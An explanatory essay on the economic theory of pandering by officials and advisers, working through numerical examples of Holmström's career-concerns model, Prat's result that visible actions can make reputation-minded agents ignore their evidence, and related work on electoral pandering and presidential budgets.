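# How transparency about actions can increase pandering by advisers and officials

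## Principals, agents and reputations: the basic ideas

In the economic theory of government and advice, pandering means choosing what an audience expects or favours when one's own evidence suggests that another choice would serve the audience better. Over the past few decades, economists and political scientists have shown that pandering can arise even when officials are capable and well-meaning and voters are perfectly rational, although everyday complaints blame politicians' character or foolish voters. They have also shown that letting voters see more of what officials do can make it worse.

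Suppose an elected official must decide whether to impose a safety regulation, such as requiring a rear-facing camera in every new car. Most voters think the measure is probably a good idea, but the official has seen evidence that makes her doubt it. She must decide in public, she faces re-election soon, and voters may not find out for years whether the measure was worth its cost. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, give a numerical example of this kind of case.

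The voters are the principal, the people for whom a decision is made and who judge whoever makes it. The official is the agent, who decides for them and knows something they do not. The right choice depends on the state of the world, which here is whether the measure's benefits exceed its costs. The voters cannot observe this, but they have a prior, a belief they hold before the official acts. In this example, they think the measure is 60 per cent likely to be right. "Popular" here means only that voters think the measure is probably right, not that they like cameras for their own sake. The official has a private signal, imperfect evidence that only she sees, which points to the right choice 75 per cent of the time.

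Her signal is negative. To work out how far she should trust it she can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

Pr(claim | evidence) = Pr(evidence | claim) × Pr(claim) / Pr(evidence)

The prior probability that the measure is wrong is 0.4. Her signal is negative three times in four when the measure is wrong and one time in four when it is right, so the total probability of a negative signal is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. After a negative signal, the probability that the measure is wrong is 0.30 / 0.45, or two thirds, so voters who knew what she knows would want her to drop it.

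But the voters also use the official's choice to judge her ability. They don't know whether she is an expert, who always identifies the right choice, or an ordinary official with the 75 per cent signal, and they initially think the two are equally likely. Suppose both types did what they thought best. Experts would adopt the measure 60 per cent of the time, because it is right that often. Ordinary officials would adopt it 55 per cent of the time (0.45 when it is right, plus 0.10 by mistake). By Bayes' rule, voters who see the measure adopted should raise their estimate that she is an expert from 50 to about 52 per cent, and voters who see it dropped should lower it to about 47. Dropping a popular measure is weak evidence of poor judgement, since less able officials do it by mistake more often. An official who cares enough about seeming expert therefore has a reason to adopt a measure she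 thinks is wrong.

Economists work out how far pandering goes by looking for an equilibrium, a stable outcome in which nobody gains by changing her own behaviour and voters' beliefs fit what officials actually do. In a separating equilibrium, agents' choices reveal their private signals. In a pooling equilibrium, all agents choose alike, so their choices reveal nothing and their private evidence goes unused. The camera case falls in between. If ordinary officials overrode their evidence too often, they would adopt the measure more often than experts do, and voters would read adoption as a sign of mediocrity. On these numbers, the reputational gain disappears once an ordinary official overrides one negative signal in nine, because both sorts then adopt the measure 60 per cent of the time. Pandering can be much worse under other assumptions. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*,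 find that officials always choose the popular action when they value office strongly and voters cannot learn before the election whether the decision was right.

Agents also differ in the reputation they want. An agent may want to seem able, as in the camera case, or unbiased, like a regulator who fears looking captured by the industry, or to seem to share the audience's goals. Maskin and Tirole's officials want to seem to share the public's goals, because voters try to keep officials who are congruent, meaning that they want what the public would want if it were fully informed.

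### Working for an opinion

The official cares what voters think because their opinion decides her future. Economists call this motive career concerns. The standard model comes from Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982 and published in a journal as Holmström (1999). A manager's output in each period is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows her talent. No contract ties her pay to results. Employers pay her in advance and set each wage at the output they expect from her given her record. She would have no reason to work in a one-off job, but over a career she does, because good output today makes employers think she is talented and so raises tomorrow's wage.

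Employers know how much effort to expect and allow for it when they judge her talent, so she cannot fool them. But she cannot slack off, because they would put the shortfall down to lack of talent. Holmström compares her position to a rat race. The pressure is greatest early on, when employers know little about her and each result changes their estimate a lot. If her talent stays fixed, the pressure fades towards zero as her record lengthens. The economist Eugene Fama had argued in 1980 that reputation in the labour market would often make managers behave efficiently without explicit incentive contracts. Holmström found this true only under narrow assumptions. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model and left its results qualitatively unchanged.

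The last part of Holmström's paper bears more directly on pandering, because there the manager distorts her judgement and effort plays no role. She privately assesses a project that will either gain or lose one unit of money. If she is talented, the project succeeds with the probability she has observed. If she isn't, it succeeds half the time whatever she observed. The firm wants her to invest whenever her observed probability is above one half. If employers assume that she does this, and start at even odds on her talent, then by Holmström's formulas a success raises their estimate to 60 per cent, a failure lowers it to 33, and a decision not to invest leaves it at 50. When a project is only just worth doing, success and failure are about equally likely, so investing leaves her reputation at about 47 per cent on average, and she does better to pass. Employers who understand this will expect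 her to invest only in stronger projects, which makes a failure look worse. The reasoning repeats until the only equilibrium is one in which she never invests. The example is stark, and Holmström lists reasons why real managers would be less timid (a manager who knows she is undervalued, for example, may take risks to prove herself). Still, the distortion requires neither laziness nor a dishonest pay scheme, because it arises from employers using her decisions to judge her talent.

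### The presumption in favour of watching

An earlier result of Holmström's seems to point the other way, and it is the presumption that the theory of pandering has to get past. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who signs a contract with an agent whose effort she cannot see. The payoff x depends on the agent's effort a and on chance, and the contract sets the agent's pay as a function of whatever both sides can observe. Suppose that both sides could also observe some further signal y. Adding y to the contract makes both of them better off if and only if y carries information about effort that x does not already contain. In symbols, y is worthless only when the joint density of the two signals factors as

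f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

so that, for anyone who already knows x, effort has no further bearing on y. Any other signal has some value, however noisy it is, so long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Some breakdowns start in a component he can't control. A contract that takes account of which component failed is better than one that doesn't, and it pays him more when the fault was outside his control. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a contrasting example. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not the amount of damage, the size of the loss carries no information about the precautions, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

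According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard this "informativeness principle" as perhaps the most robust finding in the field. More information can never hurt the principal because she decides in advance how pay will respond to each observation, and the contract binds both sides. If using some observation would do harm, she can write a contract that ignores it.

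Full contracting assumes that the parties can fix in advance a reward that depends on everything they both observe. This assumption fails when an official's reward is her reputation. Voters sign no contract with her, and rational voters cannot decide beforehand what they will think of her if they see her drop the popular measure. They will draw whatever inference Bayes' rule supports, and she can foresee it. Holmström hinted at this problem in 1979 when he noted that an informative signal may no longer improve matters if the parties restrict themselves to a limited class of contracts.

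Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, found that better information can raise or lower effort. One of their examples is an exam. A student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and she doesn't know which. Effort adds one point to her grade, but she will make it only if it raises employers' estimate of her talent, on average, by more than some threshold between a third and two thirds of a point. If the school publishes exact grades, effort improves that estimate only if her talent is 0, so the expected gain is a third of a point and she makes no effort. If the school publishes only whether she scored at least 1, employers take a fail to mean she has no talent, while a pass groups her with the best students. Effort is then worth at least two thirds of a point, so she works.

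In that example, employers get more effort but learn less about who is talented. Pandering causes a different kind of loss, because the agent ignores evidence that the principal wanted her to use.

### What the principal can see

Transparency of action means that the principal can see what the agent did or advised. Transparency of consequence, a phrase that Fox and Van Weelden use in *Costly transparency*, means that the principal can see how the decision turned out. Principals often have one without the other. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gives the example of a large health reform, whose main provisions the public can read immediately but whose effects take years to develop. Investors in American mutual funds were in nearly the opposite position when Prat wrote. They could see each year's return, but they saw the fund's holdings only in a snapshot every six months, and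 managers could tidy up the holdings beforehand. In Prat's main theorem, seeing the consequence helps the principal, while seeing the action can lead a career-minded agent to disregard useful evidence.

Economists judge whether a principal gains or loses by looking at two benefits of accountability. Discipline is better behaviour now from agents who know that someone will judge them. Sorting is learning which agents to keep. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon made much the same distinction for elections, between sanctioning poor performance and selecting good types.

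Sorting can make up for weak discipline. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study voters who observe how incumbents perform and decide whether to replace them. When opportunistic politicians are hard to motivate, they never behave entirely as voters want, but voters still benefit by choosing whom to keep. Pandering can damage both discipline and sorting. In the camera case, the ordinary official sometimes adopts a measure she believes is wrong, which is a failure of discipline. This also makes her record look more like an expert's, so voters find it harder to tell whom to keep.

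Disclosing an agent's interests is different from disclosing her actions. If the official owned shares in a camera manufacturer and had to declare them, voters would learn something about her motives but nothing about what she decided or how it turned out. Behavioural researchers have studied whether such declarations protect people who rely on advice, and the title of a chapter by Sah, Cain and Loewenstein, *Confessing One's Sins but Still Committing Them*, suggests that they may not.

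Some familiar reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with pandering. Voters may prefer not to know certain military facts because hostile governments would learn them too. Shareholders may want their company to keep an unpatentable process from its competitors. Prat calls this the third-party rationale. It is consistent with the belief that watching improves behaviour, because the principal would like to watch but gives up some accountability to keep the information from someone else. *The More Closely We Are Watched, the Better We Behave?*, a survey chapter on the economics of transparency, adds privacy and the cost of disclosure as reasons for secrecy. It accepts all these objections to transparency as valid but finds that they have limited application in politics and corporate governance.

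Prat calls the incentive reason for secrecy the agency rationale. It would remain even if only the principal could ever see the information, because the agent behaves differently when she looks, and she may do better not to. Fund disclosure involves both reasons for secrecy. Regulators considering more frequent reports on holdings proposed a delay, usually of sixty days, which they judged long enough to stop rivals from copying a fund's trades or trading ahead of them. The delay addresses the problem of rivals, but a manager who knows that clients will read the list in two months may still buy what he expects them to approve of.

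The US Supreme Court relied on the incentive reason in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which concerned President Nixon's refusal to hand over White House tapes. The justices defended the principle that presidents may keep some discussions confidential. They wrote that people who expect their remarks to become public may "temper candor with a concern for appearances" and so harm the decision.

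## Seeing the action versus seeing the result

The voters in the camera case had to judge the official without knowing how her decision had turned out. If they could find out before the election, she would have no reason to pander. Experts are always right and ordinary officials are right three times in four, so a correct decision would raise the voters' estimate that she is an expert from 50 to about 57 per cent, whichever way she had decided. A wrong decision would prove that she is not an expert. She would therefore do best to follow her evidence, since that gives her the best chance of being right.

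Prat showed in 2005 that transparency of action can do harm even when people can also see the results. In his main model, the principal always sees how the decision turned out, and Prat asks whether she should also see the decision itself. The answer depends on whether talent is equally easy to spot in all circumstances.

### Prat's model

The state of the world, x, is either 0 or 1, and p is the probability that it is 1. An agent is good with probability γ and otherwise bad, where "good" refers only to ability. Nobody, including the agent, knows which she is. She receives a private signal y and then chooses an action a, each either 0 or 1. The decision succeeds if the action matches the state and fails otherwise.

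Ability affects only the quality of the signal. Let q1g be the probability that a good agent receives signal 1 when the state is 1, and q0g the probability that she receives signal 1 when the state is 0, which would be a false alarm. Let q1b and q0b be the same probabilities for a bad agent. Prat assumes that

0 < q0g < q0b < q1b < q1g < 1

so good agents detect state 1 more often and raise fewer false alarms. He also assumes that the signal is accurate enough for the principal to want the agent to follow it.

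The agent's payoff is the principal's belief that she is good, given what the principal has observed. The agent doesn't care which action she takes, and neither takes any effort. In a 2002 working paper, Prat derived this payoff from an election. Voters compare the incumbent with a challenger, whose probability of being good is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They keep the incumbent if she seems more likely to be good, so her chance of re-election equals the probability they assign to her being good. The principal cares about both discipline and sorting.

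Prat compares hidden actions, where the principal sees only whether the decision succeeded, with visible actions, where she also sees the action and can then work out the state of the world.

### A fund manager and a turning market

The working paper illustrates Prat's numerical example with a fund manager who must either leave her clients' portfolio alone (action 0) or reposition it (action 1). State 0 is business as usual and state 1 is a structural change, such as a turn in the market. The two states are equally likely, and so are good and bad managers. A good manager's signal is always right when there is a change, but right only half the time when there isn't. A bad manager's signal is right half the time in both states.

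Suppose that managers follow their signals and that clients see both the holdings and the result. By Bayes' rule, the clients' belief that the manager is good will be:

| | The market changed (state 1) | Business as usual (state 0) |
|---|---|---|
| She repositioned (action 1) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She left the portfolio alone (action 0) | 0 | 1/2 |

When the market hasn't changed, good and bad managers act alike, so clients learn nothing about a manager's quality. When it has changed, every good manager repositions but only half the bad ones do, so a manager who repositioned is good with probability two thirds, and one who didn't must be bad.

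Now take a manager whose signal is 0. In state 1 she would see that signal only if she were bad, and then only half the time, so its probability is 1/4. In state 0 its probability is 1/2. She therefore puts the chance that the market has changed at one third. If she honestly leaves the portfolio alone, she can expect the clients' belief to be

1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

and if she repositions it against her own evidence, she can expect

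1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9

She will reposition. Honest behaviour cannot be an equilibrium, because every manager with signal 0 would abandon it.

Pandering limited itself in the camera case, but it doesn't here. If more managers with signal 0 pretend to have seen a change, the clients' expected belief that a manager who repositions is good falls from 5/9 towards 1/2. But their belief about a manager who leaves the portfolio alone stays at 1/3, because only managers with signal 0 do that. Prat proves that, throughout his model with visible actions, if fully honest behaviour is not an equilibrium, no equilibrium reveals anything about the agents' signals. All managers then take the same action regardless of their evidence. They are right half the time, and the clients still think each of them 50 per cent likely to be good.

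Suppose the clients see only the result. An honest manager succeeds with probability 5/8 (3/4 if she is good, 1/2 if she is bad). A success raises the clients' belief that she is good to 3/5 and a failure lowers it to 1/3, so she wants only to succeed. (Prat prints 2/5 for the belief after a failure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument holds with either number.) With signal 0, she has a two-thirds chance of success if she leaves the portfolio alone and a one-third chance if she repositions it, so she follows her signal. By not looking at the holdings, the clients get the right decision with probability 5/8 instead of 1/2, and they also learn something about the manager.

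Prat uses "conformism" for the manager's behaviour when her actions are visible. The manager conforms to her clients' idea of an able manager, which may have little to do with what most people expect to happen. In the example, change is no more likely than business as usual, but she is tempted to announce that the world has changed, which might look like boldness to an outsider.

### The "smart" signal and the condition for honesty

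Prat identifies when this happens by asking which signal would make the agent look better if the principal could see it directly. He calls this the smart signal. In the example, a manager with signal 1 is good with probability 3/5 and a manager with signal 0 is good with probability 1/3, so signal 1 is smart. The smart signal can be the less reliable one. Here signal 0 is correct with probability 2/3 and signal 1 with probability 3/5, so a manager who has signal 0 but acts as if it were signal 1 discards the more reliable evidence to look better.

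An agent is always willing to act on the smart signal. The difficulty lies with the agent who receives the other one, and whether she stays honest depends on how much smarter the smart signal is. Let Q1 be the probability that an agent of unknown ability receives signal 1 in state 1, which is γq1g + (1 − γ)q1b, and let Q0 be the corresponding probability in state 0. Prat proves that honest behaviour is an equilibrium under visible actions if and only if

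(p / (1 − p)) × (Q0 / Q1) ≤ (q0b − q0g) / (q1g − q1b) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − Q0) / (1 − Q1)

The fraction in the middle is the good agent's advantage in state 0 (fewer false alarms) divided by her advantage in state 1 (more detections). If it is too small, signal 1 is so much stronger a sign of talent that no agent will reveal signal 0. If it is too large, no agent will reveal signal 1.

In the fund example good managers have no advantage in state 0, so the middle fraction is 0. The lower bound is 2/3 and the condition fails. Suppose instead that a good manager raises a false alarm in state 0 with some probability e, lower than the bad manager's one half, while everything else stays the same. The condition becomes

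1 − 2e ≥ (1 + 2e) / 3

which holds only if e is at most 1/4. At exactly 1/4, a manager with signal 0 expects a belief of 3/7 whether she is honest or pretends. If good managers' false alarms are any more frequent than that, she pretends. The good manager must therefore be clearly better than a coin toss in quiet times as well as in turbulent ones before the clients can safely look at the holdings.

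At the other extreme, suppose that each type of agent is equally accurate in both states. The middle fraction is then 1, and the condition only requires the signal to be at least as accurate as a guess based on the prior. Prat already assumes this, so the condition always holds and visible actions do no harm. Pandering vanished from the camera case once voters could see results because officials there were equally good at recognising worthwhile and worthless measures. In Prat's model, an audience with strong opinions, which most people who worry about transparency point to, is not enough to cause harm. The harm comes from talent that shows up much more in one state than in the other.

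When the condition holds, the principal should observe the agent's action, because the agent behaves the same either way and the principal learns more about her ability. When the condition fails, observing the action makes the current decision worse and leaves the principal knowing less about the agent. In the exam example, by contrast, exact grades discouraged effort but showed employers who was talented.

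Even in the favourable case, visible actions always allow a pooling equilibrium as well, in which everyone expects agents to ignore their evidence and they do. Prat compares the best equilibrium under each arrangement, so his condition establishes when honesty is possible but does not guarantee it.

### When the principal sees results only some of the time

Results often arrive late or not at all. Prat therefore lets the principal see the consequence with one probability and the action with another. He finds that for any given chance of seeing the consequence there is a maximum safe chance of seeing the action, and that this maximum never falls as consequences become easier to see. Only the risk that the principal will see her fail deters an agent from faking the smart signal. If the principal is unlikely to see failures, even a little visibility of action will encourage faking.

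In the fund example, if clients see the result with probability r, the manager stays honest as long as they see her holdings with a probability of no more than 2r / (6 + r). This limit is 2/7 if they always see the result, 2/13 if they see it half the time, and zero if they never see it. In the last case, the principal is always better off with hidden actions, as Prat points out in the working paper. The principal learns nothing about the agent whether or not actions are hidden, but when they are hidden, nobody can judge the agent, so she has no reason to distort her choice.

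The result gives a reason to make a decision public no earlier than its effects, and Prat notes that freedom-of-information laws commonly allow secrecy while a decision is pending. The result also suggests that occasional inspection can be a useful middle course between total openness and total secrecy. *Motivating Careerists* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. When policymakers value office highly enough, all types may choose alike under both full transparency and none, while an intermediate arrangement still lets the principal tell some types apart.

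### The premises, one at a time

Set out as a list of premises, Prat's argument against visible actions runs as follows:

1. The agent cares only about seeming able, and no contract gives her other reasons to act.
2. Able agents differ from the rest in what they notice, and the difference is much larger in one state than in the other.
3. The agent doesn't know how able she is.
4. The principal wants the action that is most likely to match the state, and seeing the result can only help her get it.
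5. The agent's evidence reaches her free of charge and from a source with no stake in the decision.
6. The principal can promise not to look at the action, and keep the promise.

If all six premises hold, the principal does better seeing only the result. The second premise is the condition worked out above, and it fails whenever talent is roughly even-handed. Each of the other five needs its own test.

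Few advisers care only about reputation. In the fund example, a manager with signal 0 gains 2/9 in expected reputation by pretending otherwise, but gives up 1/3 in probability of success. She would therefore stay honest, even with her holdings visible to clients, if success were worth at least 2/3 to her. On this scale, 1 is the value of moving her clients from certainty that she is bad to certainty that she is good. Either a performance fee or a conscience could make success worth that much. So the argument applies most strongly to agents whose pay depends little on results and whose future depends heavily on what people think of them. Prat's assumption that the payoff rises in exact proportion to reputation matters less. In the working paper, he reports that making actions more visible can only weaken the incentive to be honest, for any payoff that never falls as reputation rises. He could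 not extend his result about consequences to all such payoffs.

A more serious complication is that an agent may care about more than one kind of reputation. In *The Perverse Incentive of Knowing the Truth*, Garcia-Martinez (2013) adds a small chance that the expert is biased and always takes the same action whatever the evidence. An ordinary expert now wants to seem both able and unbiased, and these aims conflict when her signal favours the action a biased expert would take. If ordinary experts always avoid that action, only biased experts ever take it wrongly, so a principal who can see results can treat an error there as proof of bias. If the principal cannot see results, the action is less risky, and ordinary experts will sometimes take it when their evidence supports it. Garcia-Martinez finds that seeing consequences can therefore make an expert ignore her signal, but only if the signal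 is fairly weak and biased experts are neither very rare nor very common. Seeing consequences never has this effect in Prat's model, where the agent wants only to seem able.

Experienced professionals presumably have some idea of how good they are, and an agent who is confident in her evidence has more reason to act on it. Prat examines how far this restores honesty. If managers in the fund example know their ability exactly, there is an equilibrium in which good managers follow their signals and bad ones reposition about 92 per cent of the time, whatever they see. The clients lose nothing when a bad manager ignores her signal, because it is worthless. The decision is right five times in eight, as with hidden holdings, and the clients learn more about the manager than they could from results alone. If a manager leaves the portfolio alone and turns out to be right, their belief that she is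 good rises to about 87 per cent, because bad managers rarely leave it alone.

So in the example, the case for secrecy fails if managers fully know their own ability, but it can survive if they know it only partly. Prat gives each manager a private hint about her own ability, which is right with probability k. As long as k is below √7 − 2, or just under 65 per cent, no equilibrium reveals anything about managers' evidence, as when they knew nothing about their ability. He does not say at what value of k honesty returns, between that threshold and 1. He also notes evidence that people overestimate their own skill, which his model leaves out. An overconfident bad manager might follow her coin-toss signal as faithfully as a good manager follows hers.

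**When some errors do more harm.** Prat assumes that every error is equally harmful. Fox and Van Weelden drop this assumption and find that seeing consequences can then hurt the principal. In the camera case, the official thinks after a negative signal that there is a one-in-three chance that the measure is right. Suppose that wrongly dropping it would do three times as much harm as wrongly adopting it, because children would die. The expected harm is 1/3 × 3 = 1 from dropping it and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from adopting it, so the public would want her to adopt it even though it is probably unnecessary. But voters who learn the result will use it to judge whether she was right, and she is more likely to be right if she drops it. If they never learn the result, public opinion leads her to adopt it some of the time, and the public is better off.

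Garcia-Martinez contrasts Fox and Van Weelden's model with Prat's. In both, the expert follows her evidence more faithfully when the principal sees the consequences. This does harm in Fox and Van Weelden's model because the principal would sometimes prefer her to err on the side of caution. Many real decisions are like this, since regulators, doctors and engineers usually face some errors that are much more harmful than others.

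Fox and Van Weelden also find that when the prior is strong enough, the principal should never see both the action and the consequence. She should see only the consequence if learning it benefits her, and only the action otherwise. For questions on which the public already has a firm view, this is a stronger warning than Prat's, because in his model there are always cases in which the principal should see everything.

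Prat's agent receives her signal without effort, whereas real advisers have to study. In Bar-Isaac's *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (2012), the agent can work to find out which project will succeed. Making her choice of project visible distorts that choice, much as in Prat's model, but the distortion can raise or lower her effort. If visibility pushes an investment manager towards young companies, where success depends heavily on knowing which ones are sound, she has more reason to do her research. She has less reason if it pushes her towards an index fund, which performs the same however much she knows. In an earlier abstract, Bar-Isaac (2009) writes that visibility encourages effort when the favoured decisions reveal information to the principal, and discourages it when they conceal information. A loss of honesty may therefore be partly offset by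 a gain in expertise or made worse by a loss of it, and Prat's condition does not determine which.

Officials often get their information from people who want a particular answer. *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (Li 2024) studies a lobbyist who designs a study to persuade a politician. Able politicians already know the right answer, and less able ones rely on the study. If the public knows which way the lobbyist leans, a politician who defies him looks able, because able politicians defy him when he is wrong. Career concerns do some good in this setting, because they tempt less able politicians to defy the lobbyist too, and he has to produce a more informative study to win them over.

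This effect is weaker when the public sees the consequences. A politician who defies the lobbyist then gains credit only if she turns out to be right, so she is less tempted to defy him and a weaker study will persuade her. Suppose that the lobbyist's measure is right one time in three, that half of politicians are able, and that politicians value a good reputation as much as a correct decision. By Li's equations, a lobbyist facing a less able politician who cared nothing for reputation would get a wrong measure through half the time. If she cares about reputation, he gets it through about 46 per cent of the time when the public sees results, and only 32 per cent when it doesn't. The conclusion can reverse when the public cannot tell what the lobbyist wants, because a politician may then earn credit for defying him when she is doing what he wants. Li takes this as an argument for registers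 that make lobbyists declare their policy preferences as well as their names, such as the one the European Parliament adopted in 2019.

What the audience knows about motives is a separate choice from what it knows about actions and results. In *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), for example, experts' reports always carry their names, and the design question is how much the audience learns about the private inducements behind the reports.

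**Keeping the promise not to look.** Suppose the clients in the fund example have agreed to judge their manager by results, she has behaved honestly, and the result is bad. They now put the probability that she is good at one third. They could learn why she failed by looking at her holdings. In a third of failures, she missed a change in the market, which proves that she is bad. In the rest, she repositioned when nothing had changed. Good managers make this mistake as often as bad ones, so the clients would return to a probability of one half. Clients deciding whether to fire her would want to know which happened, and looking can no longer distort her decision because she has already made it.

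A manager who expects clients to look at his actions will not behave honestly to begin with. Prat shows that the more strongly the smart signal indicates ability, the more clients gain by looking afterwards, and the more they need to have ruled out looking beforehand. Good intentions are unlikely to be enough, so clients would need some arrangement that prevents them from seeing the information.

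Hiding the action may not prevent pandering if clients can work it out for themselves. A client who sees a poor return and reads in the newspaper that the market turned can infer that the manager did not change position. Hiding actions protects honesty only when the client cannot tell which of several choices produced the result. Large clients can also ask managers directly what they did. Prat suggests this as one possible reason why American pension funds, whose sponsors question managers about their strategy, had performed worse than mutual funds.

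## Pandering, posturing and leadership

Prat's fund manager was trying to look competent to clients who had no firm opinion about the market. Voters often do have an opinion, and an official who wants to impress them can distort her decision towards what they expect, which is pandering, or away from it, which Gersen and Stephenson call posturing. They trace both to the wish to choose as a more competent official would.

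### What counts as pandering

The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts gave the usual definition of pandering in 2001. As Snyder (2011) reports it, an official panders by carrying out "a policy that voters think is in their best interest" when she knows a different one is better for them.

The official's knowledge must include the information in the voters' opinion. Suppose the official in the camera case had weaker evidence, a signal that was right only 55 per cent of the time. After a negative signal, the measure would still be 55 per cent likely to be right by Bayes' rule, because the voters' prior of 60 per cent outweighs her evidence. She should adopt it, and any voter who knew what she knew would do the same. This is honest responsiveness, even though she has followed public opinion against her private signal. In the original case, her signal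 was right 75 per cent of the time, which was enough to outweigh the prior. When both errors are equally harmful, she should follow her signal if it is more reliable than the public's belief.

Nobody can identify pandering from the results either. If her signal is positive, she adopts the measure in good faith, but it has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong. If her signal is negative and she panders by adopting it, it still has a one in three chance of being right.

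Instead of pandering, an official can persuade voters to adopt her view. Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, describes a study in which eight American state legislators wrote to constituents about issues such as the minimum wage. Voters became significantly more likely to agree with their legislator's position, whether or not the letter gave reasons. An official who can change opinion this easily has less need to pander. Chipman also describes an experiment on US senators during the 2007 immigration debate. Senators told correspondents on both sides how they had voted, but stressed different parts of their record to each. This was not pandering, because the senators did not change their votes, though some readers came away believing that their senator held the opposite view.

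The case in *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che, Dessein and Kartik, is harder to classify. An adviser recommends one of several projects to a principal, who can also reject them all. The adviser wants some project to go ahead, so she tilts her advice towards those that look better to the principal, even when both of them would gain more from another. This fits the definition of pandering, but she does it to get a project accepted, not for her reputation. Hiding her advice would not solve the problem, because the principal has to read it.

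Outsiders rarely know what an official privately believed, so clear cases of pandering are scarce. Snyder recounts one that Shotts has used. In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers. He was now facing re-election against an opponent who was campaigning on Communist infiltration, and polls showed that the public was frightened. Warren's later writings indicate that he thought the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and was unlikely to work.

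### Why a small difference in reputation matters

In the camera case, if everyone is honest, voters think an official who adopts the measure is 52 per cent likely to be an expert, and one who drops it 47 per cent likely. Yet they also think that dropping it is 82 per cent likely to be right.

A five-point gain in reputation seems too small to make anyone act against her own judgement. Adopting the measure after a negative signal cuts her chance of being right from two thirds to one third. If her rewards rose at a constant rate with her reputation, she would do this only if she valued being known for certain as an expert, rather than as ordinary, more than six and a half times as much as getting this decision right.

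An official wins re-election if voters think she is more likely than the challenger to be an expert. If they put the challenger's chance at 50 per cent, an official at 52 per cent keeps her job and one at 47 per cent loses it. If office matters enough to her, she panders, but only some of the time, because the popular choice loses its electoral advantage once ordinary officials override one negative signal in nine. If she also cares about making the right decision, that advantage has to be just large enough to make up for the popular choice probably being wrong.

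The same arithmetic suggests that she would behave differently against a stronger or weaker challenger. If the challenger's reputation were 45 per cent, she would win whatever she decided, and if it were 55 per cent, she would lose either way.

### When unpopular decisions win elections

Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts built their 2001 model around this comparison, and added a chance that voters learn before the election whether the policy worked. In the camera case, a known success puts an honest official at 57 per cent and a known failure puts her at zero. Suppose that she cares only about winning and has a negative signal:

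| Challenger's chance of being an expert | Voters re-elect her if | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 45 per cent | they do not learn that she was wrong | Drop the measure |
| 50 per cent | she adopted it and they do not learn that she was wrong, or she dropped it and they learn that she was right | Adopt it, unless voters are more than 75 per cent likely to learn the result |
| 55 per cent | they learn that she was right | Drop the measure |

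In the middle row, she wins by adopting if voters learn nothing or if her signal was mistaken. If voters learn the result with probability r, she wins with probability (1 − r) + r/3 by adopting and 2r/3 by dropping. These probabilities are equal when r is three quarters.

The top and bottom rows show what Shotts calls true leadership. A front-runner can safely follow her evidence. An official who is behind needs a visible success, so she picks the policy most likely to produce one, and here the unpopular choice doubles her chance of re-election. According to Chipman, Shotts argues that a newly elected leader also has an electoral reason to choose the better policy, because the public has time to see it work, and that this reason weakens as the election approaches. Shotts suggests that this may explain why politicians who know the economists' case for free trade turn against it during campaigns.

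An official can also fake leadership. So far r has been the same for both choices, but results may show sooner for one policy than for the other. Suppose the official who is behind, facing a challenger at 55 per cent, gets a positive signal and so thinks the measure is 82 per cent likely to be right. Suppose also that voters have a 90 per cent chance of learning whether dropping it was right, but only a 10 per cent chance of learning whether adopting it was. If she adopts it, she wins about 8 per cent of the time. If she drops it against her own evidence, she wins when that evidence is wrong and voters find out, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this "fake leadership". Dropping the measure is unpopular and looks courageous to an outsider, but as far as she can tell it is bad for the voters.

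### Presidents and opinion polls

Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested the argument in 2004 by comparing American presidents' budget proposals with surveys of how much citizens wanted to spend. Newswise, a research news service, reports that the study covered 235 budgetary issues between 1972 and 1999, and that presidents and the public agreed on 51 per cent of them. Agreement was above 90 per cent on health, crime and Social Security, but only 32 per cent on defence and foreign aid.

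We can learn little about pandering from the average, but more from the pattern over time. When the next election was distant, a president's popularity was unrelated to whether he took the popular side. When it was close, presidents with approval below 50 per cent took the popular side more often the higher their approval, while presidents at 60 per cent or above took it less often the higher their approval. Presidents of average popularity followed opinion most closely, as we would expect from the middle row of the table.

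A president who followed public opinion only because voters are often right would have no obvious reason to follow it more in an election year, or when his popularity is average rather than very high or very low. The pattern is therefore better evidence of electoral pressure than agreement between presidents and voters would be on its own. It is weaker evidence that the presidents believed they were choosing badly, because budget records can't show what they believed. Approval is also not randomly assigned, since a president may be unpopular partly because he takes unpopular positions, and the period includes only six presidents.

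The differences between issues are also hard to explain by pandering. Voters encounter health care and crime in their daily lives, so they can probably see more easily whether a policy has worked. According to the theory, that should weaken the temptation to pander, yet presidents and voters agreed most on these issues. One possibility is that voters are better informed about familiar subjects, and presidents are right to follow their opinion.

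### Journalists, attention and timing

In 2010, Scott Ashworth and Shotts examined whether the press can reduce the pandering that occurs when voters don't learn results. They assumed that commentators are unbiased but sometimes mistaken. Snyder reports their conclusion that informative commentary usually reduces pandering but sometimes makes it worse. The reason is what they call an asymmetric burden of proof. Voters re-elect an official who made the popular choice unless someone proves her wrong, but re-elect one who made the unpopular choice only if someone proves her right.

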